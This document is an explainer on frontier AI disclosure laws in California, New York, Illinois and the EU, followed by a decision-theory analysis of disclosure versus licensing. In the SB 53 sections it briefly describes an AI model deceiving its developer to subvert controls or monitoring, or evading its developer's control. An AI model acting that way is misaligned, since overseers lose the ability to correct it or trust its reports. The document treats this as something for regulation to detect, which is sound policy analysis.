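# Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers: their value across different futures, and their limits

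## What disclosure laws require of frontier AI developers

Transparency requirements oblige frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most powerful AI models, to publish or report which dangers they tested for, what they found, what they do about those dangers, and what has gone wrong. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws much like it, which take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice cover many of the same subjects.

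"Frontier" loosely describes the most capable AI models. Lawmakers needed a measurable definition, so they based it on the amount of computation used in training. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer. Most of the heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers.

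Computation is only a proxy for danger, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that California may then need another law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

Outside researchers can learn a good deal by questioning a released chatbot, but they cannot see most of what happened before the release. They do not know which tests the developer ran with the safeguards switched off, or which results worried it. They also do not know which models its staff already use in-house, or how well it guards the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. If a model deceived the company's monitoring during internal work, the public finds out only when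 the company chooses to mention it. Several developers were publishing safety plans and test results before any law required it, but the California Legislature complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

A disclosure rule requires a company to reveal information but lets it decide what to do with its product. Suppose a developer's own tests indicate that its new model gives expert-level help with making a pathogen. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish a summary of that finding but may still release the model. An audit would have an outside examiner use evidence the public does not see to check that the tests took place and produced the results in the summary. Under a licensing system, the developer could not release the model until an authority approved it. Under a liability rule, the developer could release the model without approval but would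 have to pay if someone were hurt and a court held it responsible. A halt would forbid companies to train such models for a fixed time or until some condition was met. Actual statutes mix these instruments. SB 53, for example, goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to follow their own published plans.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, an earlier California bill introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, would have forbidden developers to release a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut down a covered model completely and to hire an outside auditor every year. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering where people would use them. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI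 With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the law that followed.

Newsom then turned to a group of academic experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, whose final report appeared in June 2025. The report emphasized evidence from public disclosure by developers, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and third-party assessment. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted key elements of the report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and the statute's findings cite it with approval. SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement and compulsory audit. Three advocacy groups sponsored it (Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature). Newsom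 signed it on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, called it a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework.

The legislators acknowledged in their findings that the act aims at more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". The act contains no general duty to take that care.

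### The duties in SB 53

Much of the act depends on the term "catastrophic risk", which the California Legislature defined narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government. A developer can therefore comply fully without publishing anything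 about discrimination or lost jobs, and probably without publishing anything about fraud made up of thousands of small thefts.

The central duty falls on large developers. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include:

- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the mitigations that follow
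- the review of those mitigations before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the security of unreleased weights
- the response to critical safety incidents
- the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight

The act does not set thresholds or prescribe mitigations. A company could write a framework with very high thresholds, and the act seems to give the state no grounds to object as long as the company describes them honestly and keeps to them.

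The requirement to comply with the framework matters more than the requirement to publish it. A large developer that departs from its own framework breaks the law, so the state can now enforce what used to be a voluntary promise. But the company can still rewrite that promise. It must review the framework at least once a year, and when it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The public may therefore learn of a weaker commitment a month after the company adopted it.

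Developers must also publish a second document, the model report, by the time they release each new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller frontier developers must include roughly what an ordinary product page would: the company's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A company that already puts all this in a system card, the industry's usual name for such a document, need not write a separate report. Because the law requires only summaries, developers do not have to publish enough detail for someone else to repeat a test.

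A developer must publish a model report only when it deploys a model, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. A model used only within the company therefore requires no model report, however capable it is. Large developers must, however, send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. They are exempt from the state's public-records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. This duty covers only assessments that the company has made. The pressure to make one again comes from the company's own framework, which must describe how it assesses risk from internal use.

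Every frontier developer, large or not, must report critical safety incidents to the same office. The statute lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

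Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has been harmed. If spies copied the weights of a leading model and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not be a reportable incident. Whether a company reports an incident before anyone is harmed therefore depends largely on how it interprets the words "materially increased". The part of the same act that protects employees uses a broader definition, under which damage to property is enough.

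The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The initial report can be limited to the date, why the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Members of the public may also file reports. The office must review developers' reports, and it or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

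Members of the public cannot get these reports through a records request. From 1 January 2027, a year after the reporting duty began, the state must give them a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information. Few companies train models above the threshold, so a summary that hides their identities may not reveal much.

Some information reaches the state only if an employee reports it. California's act bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies when such an employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the act, and reports this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on it. Large developers must also run an anonymous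 internal reporting channel and give each person who uses it monthly updates. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt. Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. The developer chooses what to redact, and no official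 routinely compares the redacted and full versions.

The fine for a violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is far less. Any deterrent effect therefore probably comes more from the lawsuit and the publicity than from the fine. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no fine under it for breaching their own duties under the act.

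### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished its own law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. She had objected that the original text imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. The amendment addressed this by aligning the act with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

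The details below on the two newer state laws come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The European column combines the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, with the underlying AI Act.

| | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU Code of Practice |
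|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Same thresholds as California, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York; academic research at accredited universities in the state is exempt | Same thresholds as California | Companies that sign the code and offer models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
| What is public | Safety framework; model report; list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the yearly audit report | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
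| What goes only to the authorities | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use, every three months by default | The same | Full framework and model report; incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours where death or serious injury is imminent | The same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
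| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to file the disclosure statement | The same | Under the AI Act, 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Dates | In force 1 January 2027; first state report from 1 January 2028 | In force 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028; first state report by 1 January 2029 | AI Act duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

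Accounts of the Illinois act's start dates vary, but under the act itself, the framework and audit requirements begin in 2028. The act sets no separate date for model reports, incident reports or employee protections, so these begin when it takes effect in January 2027. For a year, large developers will therefore have to provide summaries of assessments conducted under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to publish such a framework.

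New York and Illinois changed some of California's terms as well as the dates. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe one has happened, so a company that must report to New York within three days gains little by delaying its report to California. California lets developers choose another schedule for their internal-use summaries, while the other two states require the agency's agreement. The New York State Senate's text also authorises a new office in the Department of Financial Services to consider further reporting duties by regulation, so New York could tighten its rules without a new statute. The text has no section on whistleblowers. Illinois goes beyond disclosure by requiring a yearly outside audit, and the auditor may see the unredacted documents.

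New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement. This requirement is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and neither act lets the agency refuse it because a model is unsafe.

In the European scheme, by contrast, the regulator (the AI Office) receives the full framework and a full report on each model, while the public may get only summaries. Beyond disclosure, signatories commit to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the underlying duties in the AI Act and show the Commission by other means that it does.

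Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws form a de facto national standard, because the developers they cover operate in all three states. Other states may struggle to pass similar laws. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a similar bill in Utah, HB 286, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it in the coming session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

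### Federal pre-emption

Congress could pre-empt all three state laws, meaning that federal law would override them. SB 53 expressly says that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, no federal statute pre-empts it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts of the past year to override state AI laws: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, a White House legislative framework in March, and a policy statement proposed by the Federal Trade Commission in July. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

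The bills in Congress matter more for disclosure because they target these duties directly. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the states. Section 9(b), as Broadband Breakfast quotes it, would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. It is unclear from that wording whether the word "new" would exempt duties already in law.

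That clause is now changing. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with what she calls floor pre-emption, which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The full text was not yet public at the end of November. If the bill keeps this provision, which state duties survive will depend on who judges whether they are "more protective". A 72-hour deadline or a compulsory audit would have a stronger case for surviving than California's 15-day deadline. The next Congress will take up the question in January, with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

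## Why a modest measure can be worth having in many futures

Lawmakers in three states adopted disclosure rules while experts were still arguing about how dangerous AI will become, and how soon. The most general argument for such rules starts from that disagreement and has four premises: nobody can confidently predict how AI will develop; better information about frontier models would help people make good decisions in most plausible futures; the information costs little to produce; and a government can later change or repeal a disclosure rule. If all four are true, legislators can vote for the rule without agreeing on a forecast.

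The argument is a good reason to prefer disclosure to doing nothing, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to licensing or another strong measure.

### Planning without an agreed forecast

Forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares predictions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined roughly as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some heads of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. Part of the spread comes from differing definitions, but Sarma and colleagues found that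 even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026) points out that views about AI's trajectory shape which risks and remedies policymakers put first, often without anyone saying so.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for such disputes, called robust decision making. It is meant for "deep" uncertainty, when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely future events are. People usually make the best forecast they can and choose the policy that suits it. Under deep uncertainty, this tends to make them overconfident or leave them deadlocked, arguing about the forecast instead of the policy.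 Robust decision making starts with a proposed plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Analysts run a computer model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, work out what the failures have in common, and revise the plan so that it fails less often.

One of their examples is a water agency in Southern California that had drawn up a 25-year plan without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate. Statistical analysis traced these high costs to three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a bigger climate effect on imported water than the agency expected. RAND then kept the plan's early steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and adjust the plan if the gap grew too wide. That change alone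 cut the number of expensive cases to about 30. The agency chose this adaptive version and added some recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25. The plan gained support even among customers who doubted climate change.

Disclosure rules could serve as the five-yearly check in AI policy, but the comparison overstates their value. Nobody has a model of AI policy good enough to run 200 times and trust the results. The water agency's plan also included the correction to make after a check, which a disclosure rule does not supply.

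### Information, cost and reversibility

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, gives the fullest statement of the premise that information helps. It discusses what an international panel of experts had called the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for better evidence, they may be too late, especially if capabilities jump. The dilemma is sharpest for risks such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control, which some experts think are decades away and others think could cause society-wide harm within months. The report recommends policies that generate evidence: public disclosure, access for outside researchers, and reporting of adverse events.

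*Trust but Verify* (2026), which Ziosi wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. It calls the law a critical first step but says it should not be the last.

Information has this value only if it might change someone's decision. In some models, more information makes a dangerous race worse.

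In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now while building the information and authority they would need to regulate well later. They claim that such measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that the real costs would fall on taxpayers. They did not measure these costs, but a negligible burden on companies is plausible for SB 53, since several of them were already publishing most of what the law requires.

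Sarma and colleagues list drawbacks of regulation that are easy to miss. Compliance can favour rich incumbents over start-ups, and nobody can count the research that people never began because a rule discouraged them. In the state laws, the $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier duties reduces the disadvantage to start-ups but does less about the lost research. Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can justify almost any amount of precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Winter and Bullock come close to doing this when they argue that a 5 per cent chance of some benefit would repay public spending on a measure a thousand times over. But they apply the argument only to public money, and they treat harm to innovation as a serious objection.

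*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, applies a stricter test. One of its five criteria is that a measure must impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if the risk that motivates it proves unlikely. Fist, Khan and colleagues think that legal duties to disclose how companies manage risk meet this criterion, but they prefer voluntary publication to a legal mandate for information about the science of AI progress. A claim that disclosure imposes little burden therefore has to specify which disclosures it covers.

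The reversibility premise is the weakest of the four. Winter and Bullock themselves write that regulatory regimes tend to be harder to change than people expect, and Bommasani and colleagues found that early design choices in the history of the internet can persist long after the risks have changed. Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* recommends starting with flexible, lightweight standards that can change as good practice becomes clearer. That would help, but a legislature still has to find time to revise them, and a company cannot take back what it has published.

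Disclosure requirements leave a government more options than licensing does. A government that has adopted disclosure can still adopt licensing next year, or repeal the rule and do nothing. If it adopts licensing first and this delays a useful medical model by a year, repealing the licensing rule later does not help the patients who went without the model that year.

### Five futures

Disclosure achieves much more in some futures than in others. The five futures below can overlap. For instance, a few firms could race ahead and hide what they find while the government is unable to respond.

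**Slow progress with ordinary harms.** Suppose AI improves gradually and causes the same kinds of harm as other technologies, such as fraud, biased decisions and accidents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* presents something like this as the median outcome. It recommends making the reduction of uncertainty a major policy goal and warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse. Disclosure fits that advice. If years of detailed reports turned up nothing alarming, legislators would have a reason not to regulate more heavily. But the state laws limit their main reporting duties to catastrophic risk, so the reports would mostly omit the harms people suffered in this future. A broader disclosure law would do more good here than SB 53.

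**Fast progress by a few firms.** The public knows least in this future and would gain most from knowing more. Fist and colleagues note that much of the best information about AI systems doing AI research stays inside the companies. With so few firms, a state office could in principle read everything they file. The summaries of risk from internal use would be especially valuable, since the most capable models might be used inside a company for months before anyone outside could try them.

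Scheduled reports can lag behind AI development. A LessWrong post, *Attaching requirements to model releases has serious downsides*, points out that regular reporting schedules in effect use results from an earlier model as evidence about the safety of a later one. This is fine while development is slow and continuous and the safeguards have some margin. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. At that rate, capabilities grow by about half between quarterly summaries. Sarma and colleagues conclude that if transformative systems arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions, and they recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

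**Developers who conceal.** A disclosure rule relies on companies to report what they know. A developer can describe an alarming test result vaguely, redact it, or avoid running the test at all. Bommasani and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which suppressed independent research, and energy companies, which had documented the risks of climate change internally. They say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI developers. They propose outside verification, but SB 53 does not require an audit.

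Disclosure still has some value here because it puts the company on record. An employee who knows the real result can compare it with the published one, and Anthropic argues that making it illegal to lie about compliance gives employees a clear violation to report under existing whistleblower protections. This depends on someone inside the company being willing to speak.

**Capable models spread widely.** If hundreds of organisations can build or copy a dangerous model, rules for a handful of rich developers miss most of them. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, that models needed less computation to reach a given level of performance. The computing threshold in the state laws may therefore cover today's dangerous models but miss equally dangerous ones later. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government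 Intervention* criticises attempts to stop the spread of AI as brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, and recommends defences distributed across society. Disclosure rules depend on much the same chokepoint. In this future, they would be useful mainly at the start. If the leading developers report a dangerous capability before it becomes common, hospitals, banks and software companies have some time to prepare.

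**A government unable to act.** In this future, developers file accurate reports on time, but the government does not act on them. Fist and colleagues say that the US government lacks the well-resourced institutions it needs to keep up with the automation of AI research. They would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Researchers, insurers, customers and courts could still use the public documents, but not the confidential ones, which include the incident reports and the summaries of internal use.

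Licensing would probably do worse than disclosure under such a government, since an office that cannot read reports properly cannot judge licence applications either. Governments can partly remedy this by deciding on their response in advance. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends that governments revisit their plans whenever conditions reach signposts agreed beforehand, because otherwise they tend to react to whichever risk is in the news.

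### What "robust" means depends on the criterion

Whether disclosure is robust, meaning that it does acceptably in every future considered, depends heavily on what counts as acceptable. The table illustrates this with an invented example. Its first three columns of numbers give the harm that each policy averts, in arbitrary units, in a slow future, a fast future with a few leading firms, and a diffuse future in which capable models spread widely. A negative number means the policy does more harm than good, for example by delaying useful products. Nobody has measured any of these quantities.

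| | Slow | Fast | Diffuse | Average at equal odds | Worst case | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 | 7 |
| Licensing | −4 | 10 | −2 | 1.33 | −4 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Disclosure is better than doing nothing in the slow and fast futures and no worse in the diffuse one, a relation decision theorists call dominance. Anyone who accepts the numbers should prefer disclosure, whatever probabilities they give to the three futures. This is the strongest form of the many-futures argument, and it explains how people with very different forecasts can agree on the policy.

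The comparison with licensing is less simple. If the aim is to make the worst case as good as possible, disclosure is better, because its lowest score is 0 and licensing's is −4. Doing nothing also has a lowest score of 0, so this criterion alone cannot separate it from disclosure. If the three futures are equally likely, disclosure also has a higher average score than licensing.

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed another criterion, based on regret, which is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Disclosure has a regret of 7 in the fast future, where it averts 3 units of damage and licensing averts 10. Its regret in the other two futures is zero. Licensing has a regret of 6 in the slow future, where it does 4 units of damage and disclosure averts 2. Its regret is 2 in the diffuse future and zero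 in the fast one. Someone who wants the smallest maximum regret should therefore choose licensing.

The ranking by average also depends heavily on the probability of the fast future, which nobody knows how to estimate. If that probability is *p* and the other two futures are equally likely, disclosure averts 1 + 2*p* on average and licensing averts 13*p* − 3. Licensing does better when *p* exceeds 4/11, or about 36 per cent. When all three futures are equally likely, *p* is about 33 per cent, so an increase of about three percentage points would reverse the order.

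A planner could instead set a standard and accept any policy that meets it in every future. The water agency was less strict and chose a plan that still broke its cost limit in 25 of the 200 cases. Either way, the result depends heavily on the standard. If a policy only has to avoid doing net harm, disclosure and inaction pass and licensing fails. If it has to come within 6 units of the best available policy, only licensing passes. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this way of choosing gets its appeal from probabilities that its users hold but do not state, and why anyone should settle for good enough when they could look for the best. The first worry clearly applies here, because leaving a future out of the table amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

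A robust policy can also be a strong one. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compared climate policies across 100 model structures built from the published literature and ranked the policies by maximum regret. Accounting for the disagreement between models supported faster cuts in emissions. Whether caution favours a weaker or a stronger policy depends on which mistake would do more harm.

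Disclosure's dominance over inaction is also fragile, because any compliance cost in the diffuse future, where the rule does no good, ends it. Suppose that cost is 1 unit. Disclosure then scores −1 in that future, and doing nothing has the better worst case. The average for disclosure falls to 1.33, level with licensing. It still beats inaction on average unless the diffuse future is more than about 71 per cent likely, again with the rest split equally. Since real laws always cost something, supporters of disclosure cannot quite claim that it is better than nothing in every future. They can claim that it is better on average unless the diffuse future is much more likely than the others, which should be enough for most people.

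So far the example has treated disclosure and licensing as rivals. A government could adopt both. If their effects simply add up, with the original numbers, the pair averts −2, 13 and −2, which averages 3. That is better than either policy alone, and the pair also has the lowest maximum regret, at 4. Adding disclosure to licensing never hurts in this version, so the question of which is better hardly matters unless the two compete for something scarce, such as legislators' time. (The maximum regret of disclosure alone rises from 7 to 10 once the pair becomes available, although disclosure achieves exactly what it did before. Some theorists count this dependence on the list of options as a defect of the regret criterion.)

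The effects may well not add up. A licensing authority would demand the test results anyway, and disclosure might then contribute very little.

A third option is to adopt disclosure now and add licensing only if the reports show that the fast future has arrived. Winter and Bullock recommend roughly this strategy. With perfect timing, it averts 2, 13 and 0 units in the three futures, an average of 5. If licensing comes late, waiting still beats adopting both at once as long as licensing achieves more than 40 per cent of its 10 units. The strategy works only if the reports reveal the danger and the government then responds.

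### What a warning is worth

Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, the expected gain from being able to decide after learning something instead of before. In another invented case, a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous and nobody acts, the loss is 10. A safeguard prevents that loss entirely but brings a loss of 3 of its own.

With no further information, the state can either always require the safeguard, at a cost of 3, or never require it, at an expected loss of 2 (20 per cent of 10). The expected loss is smaller, so the state accepts the risk. In general, it should require the safeguard only when the chance of danger exceeds 30 per cent.

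Now suppose a perfect test reveals whether the model is dangerous. The state pays for the safeguard only in the 20 per cent of cases where it is needed, so the average cost across all cases is 0.6. The expected loss falls from 2 to 0.6, so perfect information is worth 1.4.

Real reports are less reliable. If a report warns about half of the dangerous models and, falsely, about 10 per cent of the safe ones, it gives a warning in 18 per cent of all cases, 10 per cent from dangerous models and 8 per cent from safe ones. After a warning, the chance of danger is 10 out of 18, or about 56 per cent, which easily justifies the safeguard. The average loss is 0.54 from safeguards and 1.0 from the dangerous models that the report misses, which are 10 per cent of all cases. The total is 1.54, so the report is worth 0.46, about a third of what perfect information would be worth.

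That figure assumes that the state always acts on a warning. If it acts on only three warnings in ten, the value drops to 0.14. If preparing and reading the report costs 0.2 per model, the report is well worth having when the state always acts, but it costs more than it is worth when the state acts on only three warnings in ten.

If the report catches only 10 per cent of the dangerous models, it is worth nothing even to an attentive government. It warns about dangerous and safe models equally often, so a warning leaves the chance of danger at 20 per cent and gives the government no reason to change course. At this rate of false alarms, a report has to catch more than about 17 per cent of the dangerous models to be worth anything. A company that conceals can bring its reports below that threshold without lying outright, by running tests that rarely find trouble.

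The bad futures described earlier are also worse in combination than any of them is alone. If the report catches a quarter of the dangerous models, it is worth 0.11 to a government that acts on every warning and about 0.03 to one that acts on three in ten.

The value of information also depends on the starting probability, which complicates the argument from many futures. Information is worth most to people who are undecided. Perfect information would be worth 2.1 to a state that puts the chance of danger at 30 per cent. It would be worth only 0.07 to a state that puts the chance at 1 per cent, which would almost always do nothing anyway, and 0.15 to one that puts it at 95 per cent, which would almost always require the safeguard anyway. People at either extreme may support disclosure, but they should not expect to gain much from it themselves. A pessimist has a better reason to support it,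 which is that the report might change the mind of a legislator who thinks the chance is 20 per cent.

The example leaves out one benefit. Even if no official reads the report, a company that must publish its tests may run better ones, or fix a problem before it has to describe it.

### Why a robust measure can still be a low priority

A policy that is never worse than doing nothing may be only slightly better. In the first example, a rule that averted 0.1, 0.1 and 0 would also dominate inaction. The many-futures argument would support that rule just as firmly, because the argument doesn't depend on how large the benefit is.

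*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* gives governments two criteria for choosing among preparations when they cannot afford them all: value across many possible futures, and low-cost protection against the most severe ones. Disclosure does well on the first. It is also cheap, but it doesn't protect much against severe futures by itself. In the example's fast future, it leaves 7 of the 10 units of harm that licensing would have averted.

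So people can reasonably support disclosure and still put most of their effort elsewhere. Suppose an advocate thinks the fast future is 60 per cent likely. By the earlier formulas, disclosure averts 2.2 units on average and licensing averts 4.8. She should vote for a disclosure bill if one comes up, but if she has time for only one campaign, licensing is the better choice on these numbers.

Licensing is the better use of her time only if she has a decent chance of winning. If a disclosure bill is sure to pass with her help and would fail without it, and a failed campaign for licensing achieves nothing, that chance must be better than about 46 per cent. Winter and Bullock make a similar point to readers who want stricter rules. They say that far more sweeping policies, such as an international treaty prohibiting frontier development, have no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America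 or Europe, and that these readers should support the modest measures while still campaigning for the ambitious ones. That advice assumes that a disclosure law does not use up the political will for anything stronger.

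## Who supports disclosure rules, and who thinks them a distraction

Some people who expect very different futures have jointly endorsed disclosure in writing. Their agreement is good evidence that disclosure does little harm, but much weaker evidence that it does much good, which is the point many critics dispute.

### Two joint statements

In October 2024, a few weeks after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who disagreed about the bill, published a joint proposal, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (TIME, 2024). Ball was a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI on governance and on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), and now ran the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Neither claimed to know how far AI would advance in the next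 decade, and they listed views ranging from an effect like that of the word processor to the arrival of a new species more intelligent than people.

They shared a complaint that the leading companies do the most advanced research and rarely publish it. A public that doesn't know what the companies are building may pass harmful laws or fail to act when it should. They also feared that a company could build a system of world-changing power almost entirely in secret, which they considered inconsistent with republican government.

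Ball and Kokotajlo proposed four measures, which companies could adopt voluntarily or under a law:

- The public would learn when a company first observes that a model has reached a major new capability, as the company's own safety plan defines it. The company would not have to explain how it got there, and a federal agency could make the announcement without naming it.
- Companies would publish the goals and principles that they train their models to follow.
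- Companies would publish their safety cases, the arguments for why their models won't cause a catastrophe, with redactions. No regulator would have to approve them.
- Whistleblowers would get protection, with the last version of SB 1047 as the starting point.

The two opponents who signed the proposal favoured transparency partly because they thought it more likely than other regulation to win wide support. They were looking for something both could sign, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the proposal contains the most useful measures.

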